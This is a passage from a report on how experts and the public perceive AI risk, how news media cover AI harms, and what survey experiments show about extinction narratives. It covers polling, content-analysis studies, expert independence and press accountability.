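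Brauner and colleagues present this difference in weighting as one of two sources of disagreement, but it contributes very little to the gap. Applying the experts' formula to the public's average ratings of risk and benefit gives −20, the same score the public gave. The groups disagree because they see different amounts of risk and benefit. Under the experts' weights, the difference in perceived benefit accounts for about four-fifths of the gap. If these associations are causal, convincing people that AI is safe would leave most of the gap.

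The averages also hide disagreements that run in both directions, as the ratings of likelihood show:

| Within ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

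Experts thought crime and job loss were more likely than the public did, so they are not complacent about immediate harms. But the public was much more likely than experts to expect outcomes associated with existential risk.

Part of that last difference may be noise. The public's averages are closer to zero than the experts', which Brauner and colleagues take as a sign that experts make finer judgments. Careless answering would produce the same pattern, because random answers average out to zero. The public rated AI that decides on hiring and firing at −46 overall, slightly worse than AI that destroys humanity at −43, and it's hard to believe that many people hold that as a considered view. (Experts gave the destruction of humanity −81. The paper's text describes the public as more negative than the experts on this statement, but its table shows the reverse.) Random answers can pull an average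 towards zero but not past it, so the disagreement about losing control of AI is probably real. However, only about 25 experts rated each statement, so all the expert figures are rough.

The researchers set a low threshold for expertise, accepting anyone with at least basic knowledge and more than a year in the field. They contacted about 450 people through their own networks and addresses from journals and conferences. Of the 119 participants, 62 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge rather than as experts. Half had five years of experience or less, and most worked in Germany. Their answers are good evidence about European academics, many of them young, but weaker evidence about the people who know frontier AI best.

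### American experts and their forecasts

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults in the United States in 2024. Seventy-six percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15 percent expected harm. Among the public, 24 percent expected benefit and 43 percent expected harm. Seventy-three percent of experts thought AI would improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of the public.

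Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, includes more of Pew's results. Experts were far more positive than the public about AI's effect on the economy (69 percent against 21 percent) and on medical care (84 against 44). The two groups nearly agreed on elections, where 11 percent of experts and 9 percent of the public expected a good effect. Many experts also saw a threat to work, with 39 percent expecting fewer jobs, twice the share who expected more.

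The two groups agreed on regulation. In *What Do You Think About AI?*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Pew's Giancarlo Pasquini said that 56 percent of experts and 58 percent of the public worried that the United States would not go far enough in regulating AI. The experts in this survey would therefore give little support to a politician who resists regulation on the grounds that the public is ignorant.

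Pew counted people as experts if they had written for or presented at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024 and said that their work related to AI. This definition included people who study business or ethics as well as engineers. It also favored optimists, because people who think AI does more harm than good are less likely to build a career on it, and people with careers in AI stand to gain from its success. But experts also know more about AI than most people, which could make them more hopeful too.

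Slower AI development appears to have majority support among both AI researchers and the public. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 77 percent of the public chose slowing or stopping. The surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results means little.

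Experts also expect AI to advance faster than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which draws on computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers, and puts many of the same questions to the public. According to Stanford HAI, the public's forecasts of what AI will be able to do matched the experts' in only 9 percent of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. The typical expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, and the typical member of the public thought 10 percent. (The chapter's list of highlights gives 80 percent for the experts, evidently a slip, because the chapter puts the gap at 8.2 points.)

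This may be part of the reason why so few voters make AI a priority, since a danger that seems far off can wait.

Expert forecasts are shaky. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three weaknesses of expert surveys: the wording sways the answers, the people who reply differ from those who don't, and respondents stay close to any number they have just seen. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, was 2061 in a 2018 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey. Researchers may have learned something in between, or they may have followed an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away. The organizers of one expert panel hope to distinguish between these two explanations by surveying the same people repeatedly and tracking who changes their mind and when.

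### Where the experts disagree

University researchers tend to doubt the most dramatic forecasts more than company researchers do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The worry is that AI could improve itself faster and faster until people can no longer follow its progress. The interviewees agreed that such self-improvement was possible, but the academics were more skeptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

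Company researchers may believe in explosive growth more than academics do because their employers' value depends on it, or because they see unreleased models.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by a university AI researcher, traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name because earlier researchers had promised too much. Academics learned to value rigorous results over predictions. The essay's author thinks this caution is less applicable now, because AI can already do so much that arguments about where it is heading need little speculation. It has become very hard to find a concrete task that researchers are confident AI will remain unable to do for long. Some researchers say that AI will soon surpass people at every mental task, yet as far as the author can tell, they haven't changed how they live. They resemble the voters who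 think extinction is likely but don't rank AI among their top issues.

Several skeptical arguments don't depend on what AI can do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even very capable AI will take decades to change society, because companies, laws and habits adapt slowly. They also argued that a capable system need not be hard to control, since people can restrict what it does. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and flatters companies by making their products sound almost all-powerful. Brauner and colleagues cite a related argument from 2019 that experts can amplify public fear of an existential threat when no disaster has occurred and the fear rests on the experts' own discussion.

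Rapid adoption of AI would count against the prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Bender and Gebru's objection depends on public attention being scarce, so that worry about extinction crowds out worry about fraud or bias. Poll respondents report high concern about both, but this does not refute the objection, because any competition would more likely show up in how much people think about each, or how much time legislators give it.

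### How experts reach the public

Most people do not read surveys of researchers. They are more likely to hear about a joint statement, because journalists can report one in a sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears openly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed alongside leading academics. They gave up little by signing, because the statement required no action from anyone.

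Later statements included demands. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until the public supports developing superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Rather different groups issued four more statements in 2026.

- In March, unions, faith groups and campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, who speak for members and believers and do not rely on technical knowledge.
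- In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research.
- In September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the same danger through a program at the University of Cambridge. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that it urged governments to prepare now.
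- In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. According to Amprazis (2026), in *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες*, an article on a Greek technology site, they wanted compulsory safety standards, independent checks and a record of serious incidents.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, signed the 2023 and 2025 statements and both of the scientists' appeals in the autumn of 2026. Reporters rely on a few famous names, so the public may see a steadily growing consensus when it is partly the same people speaking out repeatedly. But many others have also signed, including 400 scientists on one list and 1,171 employees on another.

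Experts advise governments more formally through the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarizes the evidence but makes no policy recommendations, so its readers are mostly officials, journalists and other experts. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell also testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, together with Anthropic's chief executive. Books reach fewer people than television, but they let an author make the whole case. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024) attacks exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

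Many researchers misjudge how the public thinks about AI. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM that a University College London survey had found that AI researchers attribute public distrust to poor knowledge of AI. Her institute's survey of 3,513 British adults suggested that people hold nuanced views without knowing the technical details. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people with more education, and more knowledge of ChatGPT, saw greater risks in AI. If that holds generally, experts are unlikely to reduce public concern by explaining the technology better.

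### Whom people trust

In October 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Forty-eight percent picked independent experts outside government and the AI industry, and 33 percent picked a new federal agency. Twenty-one percent picked AI companies, and the same share picked an international organization such as one run by the United Nations. Seventeen percent trusted none of the options.

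Independent experts lead clearly, but about half of the public left them out of its top three. Americans seem to trust experts more than they trust international bodies, which is awkward for the 400 scientists who were asking for such a body that same month.

The leaders of AI companies do badly in other polls too. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 3 percent of respondents said they had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21 percent said some, 29 percent said not so much, and 45 percent said none at all. The 24 percent who had a lot of or some trust isn't directly comparable to Navigator's 21 percent, because Navigator asked people to rank regulators and Quinnipiac asked how much they trusted one group.

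In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and Singapore had the highest share at 81 percent. Wording matters too. When Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively" that year, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to do it. Outside experts may carry unusual weight in the United States because the alternatives are so unpopular, and Singaporeans could easily rank a government agency first if asked Navigator's question.

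### How independent the experts are

Navigator's respondents endorsed experts with no ties to the industry, but it's unclear how many such experts exist. The September paper, for example, came from a university, but Stan lists among its authors OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Another author, Dawn Song, is both a professor at the University of California, Berkeley and Meta's vice president of AI research. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. Some of the main evidence came from Anthropic, including the figure that AI's share of the company's approved code had risen from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

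AI companies fund university research, fellowships and conferences, and they donate to think tanks that write about AI policy. The companies seldom dictate what the work concludes. Their money is more likely to lead researchers who hope for another grant to avoid certain topics, which is hard to detect because nobody can count studies that were never started.

Academics can depend on a developer even when it doesn't fund them. Like outside evaluators, they need the developer to give them access to its unreleased models or internal records, and they can lose that access if they criticize the developer.

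People also move between universities, companies and think tanks, and a doctoral student who might want a job at a developer in two years has a reason to avoid criticizing it now. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect the company. By his own account, his job had affected what he felt able to say, even though he was among the most eminent people in the field.

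Donors who worry about existential risk are another source of pressure. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research, and it has also paid for policy fellowships in Washington. Critics say this money rewards people for finding catastrophic risks and helps make one school of thought look like the consensus. For instance, Field and colleagues conducted their interviews through a training program for AI safety researchers, and an interviewer from that community might attract sympathetic interviewees and ask questions that suit them. Money from these donors is also not fully separate from industry money. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were both early investors in Anthropic.

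The argument against relying on such experts is that accountability requires a forum able to judge the company, and experts who depend on the company for money, data or a future job are badly placed to judge it.

Defenders answer that these pressures push researchers in different directions. A company would rather hear that its model is safe, while a donor who fears extinction may be more interested in hearing that it isn't, so a conclusion shared by researchers with both kinds of funding deserves more confidence. This argument works well for a claim such as "developers need independent checks", which would burden companies. It is weaker for the claim that AI will soon be enormously powerful, because that belief attracts investors to the companies and makes the donors' cause look more urgent.

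Another reply is that many insiders speak against their own interests. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow the work they are paid to do. This is some evidence of independence, though they asked for fairly little. They wanted the government to help develop tools for a possible later coordinated slowdown, and none of their employers had to slow down in the meantime. The October scientists' demand for compulsory standards would burden the companies more, so a company employee who backed it would give stronger evidence of independence.

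The most practical argument for relying on experts with ties to developers is that nobody else knows enough. A panel without such ties would exclude most people who have worked on frontier AI. Public money can support some independent research. The German Research Foundation, which is state-financed, paid for the Aachen study, and a British research council funded the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey. But both projects studied public opinion, which requires only a questionnaire and a sample. Researchers who want to study an unreleased model still need the developer's permission, even if they have public funding.

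The remaining option is disclosure, which lets an audience discount what it hears, but only if the disclosure accompanies the warning. A reporter can truthfully introduce Song as a Berkeley professor or as a Meta vice president. In a country where 74 percent of people have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, that choice could easily determine whether viewers believe her.

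## What news coverage tells people about AI risk

Reporters choose which dangers to write about, which experts to quote and how to introduce them. Researchers study these choices through content analysis, which means sorting a large set of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. The most detailed studies cover articles from before 2025, so they describe what people had been reading for years before the warnings of 2026.

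### How researchers measure coverage

In a content analysis, researchers choose news outlets and search for articles that mention AI. Searching for "AI" also returns articles about Air India, so they filter out irrelevant articles. They then list and define the items to look for, such as job losses or a quotation from a company. Coders read the articles and mark which items appear. At least two people code some of the same articles separately, because if they often disagree, the definitions are too vague for the totals to mean much. The usual measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

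For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) trained three graduate students to code 208 news articles by hand for 40 features. The articles appeared in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Agreement between the coders was generally above 0.80. Human coders can pick up irony and context, but they are slow, so studies that rely on them tend to be small.

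Larger studies give the articles to an AI model and check a sample of its labels against human ones. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had two people sort 1,060 short summaries of harms, with an agreement of 0.97, and then had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the same summaries. On a scale where 1 would mean finding every case the humans found and adding no others, the model averaged 0.60. The researchers kept only the six of their 12 categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases. Even in some of these, more than a third of the model's labels differed from the humans', although many of its choices were plausible. The results are good enough to tell a common topic from a rare one, but a gap of two or three percentage points between topics could easily come from the model's errors.

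### Which dangers get covered

Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Their final set contains 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that reported at least one harm or risk. An article could count in several categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, political manipulation, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
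| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, incitement | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Roughly 1,180 articles covered existential risk, or about 3 percent of the 42,853 AI articles that the researchers collected before filtering for harms. Among the articles left after filtering, privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 percent, nearly twice the share for existential risk. These figures give little support to Bender and Gebru's worry that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms to people.

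The ranking was similar around the world. Societal harms came first in every region, from 43 percent of articles in the Middle East to 56 percent in Africa. Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent each, and the least in Africa. North America was slightly below average at 6.7 percent. Content safety's share of coverage in the Middle East was almost twice its global share. The sample leaves out Latin America and articles in other languages, and paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from including almost three-quarters of the articles they wanted.

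Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets on the far left and far right reported more risks than those in the center. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing outlets (9.1 percent of articles versus 6.8 percent) and environmental harm less often (0.7 percent versus 2.4 percent).

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries (the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa) in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). GPT-4o read 12,385 articles and wrote a one-sentence summary of every harm in them. It then sorted the 36,793 summaries into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o scored 0.90 this time, against a sample of 300 human labels. The two studies use the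 same news database and cover the same period, so they do not confirm each other independently.

News outlets in different countries emphasized different risks. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 45 percent of South African articles, 37 percent of American ones and 25 percent of Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, appeared in 39 percent of Australian articles, the highest share, and 31 percent of American ones, the lowest. Across all six countries, only 9 percent of articles dealt with people relying too much on AI or losing control of their own decisions.

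In the American results, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 25 percent of articles from left-wing ones. These totals can mislead because the outlets often covered different kinds of discrimination. Right-wing outlets often wrote about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of color. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified her. On safety, left-wing outlets described chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets described AI that could wipe out humanity.

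The choice of categories can reverse a result. In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets in North America reported societal harms more often than any other group, but in the six-country study, right-wing American outlets reported socioeconomic harms least often. The likely reason is that political manipulation counts as a societal harm in the first study but as misuse in the second, and right-wing outlets have the highest share of all in the misuse category.

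### How the tone has changed

Before ChatGPT was released, the main complaint about AI in the elite American press was that it did not work very well. Vicsek and colleagues found statements about AI's technical shortcomings in 53 percent of the 208 articles they studied. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 percent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 percent.

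North American coverage of AI has since been more negative than coverage elsewhere, partly because North American news is negative about most subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two AI models identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of North American articles leaned towards caution, while those elsewhere leaned more towards innovation and cooperation. The models rated 33 percent of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. They also rated 4,000 articles on other subjects, and 41 percent of the North American ones were negative, a higher share than for AI.

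When Piper and Pearman then compared articles with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Adjusting for tone may go too far, because a real danger makes articles about it negative. The comparison with articles on other subjects is more convincing.

Newspapers elsewhere have also been less enthusiastic about AI than their critics assume. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that coverage repeatedly presented AI's advance as inevitable and where it will lead as unknown. Readers who accept this idea have little reason to ask who decided to build AI.

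The opposing idea, that people could choose to slow AI down, was also circulating well before 2026. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They identified three main debates about AI, and whether to slow it down or speed it up was a central part of one of them.

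The broadest evidence for 2026 comes from CARMA, a firm that monitors media coverage for companies. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) evaluated 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 outlets in 45 countries and territories. The share of negative articles rose from 13 percent in 2025 to 28 percent, and the share of positive ones fell from 57 to 47 percent. Existential risk did not drive the change. AI escaping human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in the first half of 2026. The study ends before the September warnings, which may well have reversed that order.

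Sanchis also compared news coverage with public opinion on who is responsible for AI. Articles most often presented governments and regulators as responsible for AI's future (35 percent), just ahead of AI companies (32 percent). When CARMA asked 6,300 people in 19 countries who should bear the most responsibility when AI causes harm, 33 percent chose AI companies and only 10 percent chose governments. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because responsibility for AI's future is different from blame for harm. Still, a reader who wants a developer to answer for its conduct will find many articles that present someone else as responsible.

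### Who gets quoted

Research on sources goes back to 2018, when Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, which ranged from smartphones to sex robots. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. (*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later article from the same institute, describes the third as a share of all sources, not of articles.)

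News coverage of AI still quotes people from industry more than any other group. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. People from civil society groups made up 3.5 percent of those mentioned. The Times called company employees "AI experts" but introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". In CARMA's 2026 data, chief executives made up 30 percent of commentators, other senior executives 25 percent, regulators 22 percent and academics 14 percent. (CARMA's written summary puts chief executives at "almost half", but its chart contradicts this.) Elon Musk and Sam Altman together received 58 percent of the attention given to ten leading chief executives.

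CARMA's survey found that academics were the most trusted group and chief executives were among the least trusted. Navigator's and Quinnipiac's American polls found similar results. Readers therefore hear most about AI from people they distrust.

An article's tone tends to vary with the sources it cites. Vicsek and colleagues separated people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who had developed it, from everyone else. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that cited only people with a stake, 46 percent of those that also cited others, and 12 percent of those that cited nobody with a stake. This does not prove that adding a critic makes an article critical, because a reporter who already doubts a product will look for critics. Journalists can also be critical when they cite only people with a stake. In The New York Times, 38 percent of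 such articles emphasized costs, compared with 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal.

### Relaying, explaining and uncovering

These figures treat every article alike, but journalists do at least three different jobs, and the jobs contribute very differently to accountability.

Much AI news relays claims, such as a company's statement that its model is safe or a scientist's warning that AI could kill everyone. This is useful because few people will hear a warning that no outlet reports. But whoever makes a claim largely controls its content, and a company with a press office can make one every week.

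Explaining evidence takes more work because the reporter has to find out how someone knows something and how sure they can be. One example from Vicsek and colleagues' sample is a 2021 New York Times article on how far IBM's Watson had fallen short of IBM's promises. Barakat thought The New York Times explained AI poorly. The articles she studied used "chatbot" 180 times and the names of the underlying technologies fewer than 20 times, but this is weak evidence, since "chatbot" is the word most readers know. Her stronger point is that the newspaper linked its technical terms to articles from 2020 and 2021 that did not define them clearly.

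Uncovering means publishing what an organization would not have disclosed. Allaham and colleagues mention the reporting on COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, and on the Dutch child benefit scandal. Both cases involved older algorithms used by public bodies, which often have to release records on request. Private AI developers have no such general duty, so reporters usually need an insider to talk.

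On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

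Altman replied the next day that the equity clause should never have been in the documents, that he had not known about it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. On May 22, Piper published internal documents, some signed by Altman, that gave the company broad powers over former employees' equity. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and, with limited exceptions, released them from the promise. In June, a group of current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, publicly asked for the right to warn people about risks. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities.

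This comes close to accountability as Bovens defined it. OpenAI had to explain itself, others judged the explanation inadequate, and the company gave up a power it had written into its contracts. Altman said staff had already begun to revise the exit paperwork, so people who left later might have got better terms anyway. It is harder to believe that OpenAI would have taken only a week to release people who had already signed if nobody had published the documents.

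Public opinion probably had little to do with it. Polls and Congress could not exert much pressure in six days, but OpenAI's staff and recruits could go elsewhere, and many had a direct interest in the shares. The public gained mainly because former employees could now speak. The investigation had removed an obstacle to the first step in warning people about a danger, when an insider who learns of it tells those who need to know.

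In a content analysis, Piper's first article would count as one article, the same as a report on a new smartphone.

### Access, licensing deals and rivals to the press

Reporters who cover AI developers need interviews, briefings and early access to new models, and the companies decide who gets them. Karen Hao wrote a critical profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in 2020, and by her account the company then refused to speak to her for three years. She later wrote a book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), without its cooperation. An experienced reporter with good sources can work without a company's help, but a newcomer who has to file a story on every product launch would find it much harder.

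Many publishers also take money from developers. In July 2023, the Associated Press agreed to license part of its archive to OpenAI. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, made a deal with OpenAI that December, and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, made one in May 2024. The Journal reported that its parent company's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media announced a deal with OpenAI on May 29, 2024, a week after Piper published the internal documents, and its journalists' union objected.

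Vox kept publishing critical articles about OpenAI and disclosed the deal in them, which is some evidence that such contracts don't prevent critical coverage. The concern, as with company money for university research, is that editors may never commission some investigations. Publishers can also have interests opposed to those of AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, so it has been covering companies while seeking damages from them. Philanthropic funding is another possible conflict of interest. The section of Vox that published Piper's investigation has received money from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

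Developers need the press less than they used to. CARMA found that podcasts had become a favorite place for chief executives to make a positive case for AI. A friendly host may let an executive talk for an hour or more with no critic present, whereas a newspaper might quote two sentences and then print a critic's reply. The audience is large. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54 percent of Americans got news from social media and video platforms, compared with 50 percent from television and 48 percent from news sites and apps.

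Social media also lets critics, including company insiders, make accusations publicly without going through editors or reporters, though reporters can still check whether the accusations are true. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, explained on X in May 2024 that he had resigned because safety had lost out to "shiny products", and newspapers then reported his posts. A resignation that went viral in September 2026 also reached people directly. As a result, researchers who sample only newspapers capture less and less of what people see about AI.

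### Why counting articles does not measure influence

A study might find twice as many articles about extinction from AI this year as last year. That total would count a front-page story the same as a brief item that hardly anyone opened. It also wouldn't show whether the coverage raised public concern or responded to it. McCombs and Shaw's 1968 correlation between news coverage and voters' priorities had the same limitation.

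News coverage and public opinion do not always move together. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones between 2022 and 2024, but since 2023 concern about AI ending humanity has risen among American liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. CARMA found that the share of negative articles more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share of its survey respondents who trusted AI rose from 26 to 30 percent. Perhaps people's own experience with AI influenced them more than what they read.

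A better method links coverage to individual readers. For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues repeatedly surveyed the same Dutch adults during 2023 and asked which news outlets they used. They combined the answers with 2,056 articles about ChatGPT to estimate which of them each person had seen in the four weeks before each survey. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the estimated chance of learning about it by the next survey was 54 percent for those with high exposure and 45 percent for those with low exposure. But exposure to more negative articles had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Nor did stronger language about ChatGPT affect how much they expected it to change society.

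This fits Cohen's remark about the press, although people can have heard of ChatGPT without ranking AI among the country's most important issues. The study was also a weak test of how alarming news affects people, because Dutch articles about ChatGPT did not become more negative during 2023. Its estimates of exposure were rough, since someone who reads a newspaper every day may skip every article about AI. Survey experiments, such as those in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), avoid that problem.

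## What experiments show about changing people's minds

Polls cannot show whether alarming stories worry people or worried people seek them out. A survey experiment can, because the researcher decides at random who reads what. If the researcher randomly splits 2,000 people into two groups, the groups will be nearly alike in age, politics and income, and in traits nobody thought to measure. If only one group then reads an article about AI risk, and the groups' answers afterwards differ by more than chance would produce, the article caused the difference.

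The drawback of experiments is their artificial setting. Participants read an article because they are paid to, when they might otherwise have scrolled past it. They usually answer questions minutes later, and some guess what the researchers hope to find. Many come from paid online panels such as Prolific, whose members differ from the general population in age and education. An experiment is therefore good evidence that a message can change minds, but weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary life.

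### Does talk of extinction distract from immediate harms?

Bender and Gebru's objection, that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms, is a common one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this argument from the media, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, and set it out formally:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
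2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues question whether existential risk causes the effects described in the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment could also pay for work on current problems. They are right that the causal claims lack evidence, though this doesn't show that the claims are false. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Some critics go further and accuse companies of promoting the subject to weaken regulation, as AlgorithmWatch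 does in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*.

All four effects concern companies, investors and politicians. There is also a psychological version of the argument, which concerns ordinary readers:

1. Stories about extinction make people take that danger more seriously.
2. People can pay attention to only so many dangers at once.
3. Therefore, the same stories make people take immediate harms less seriously.
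4. People who take those harms less seriously put less pressure on governments and companies to fix them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first and third steps in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

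Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They suspected that this question mixed two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they used all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

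| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

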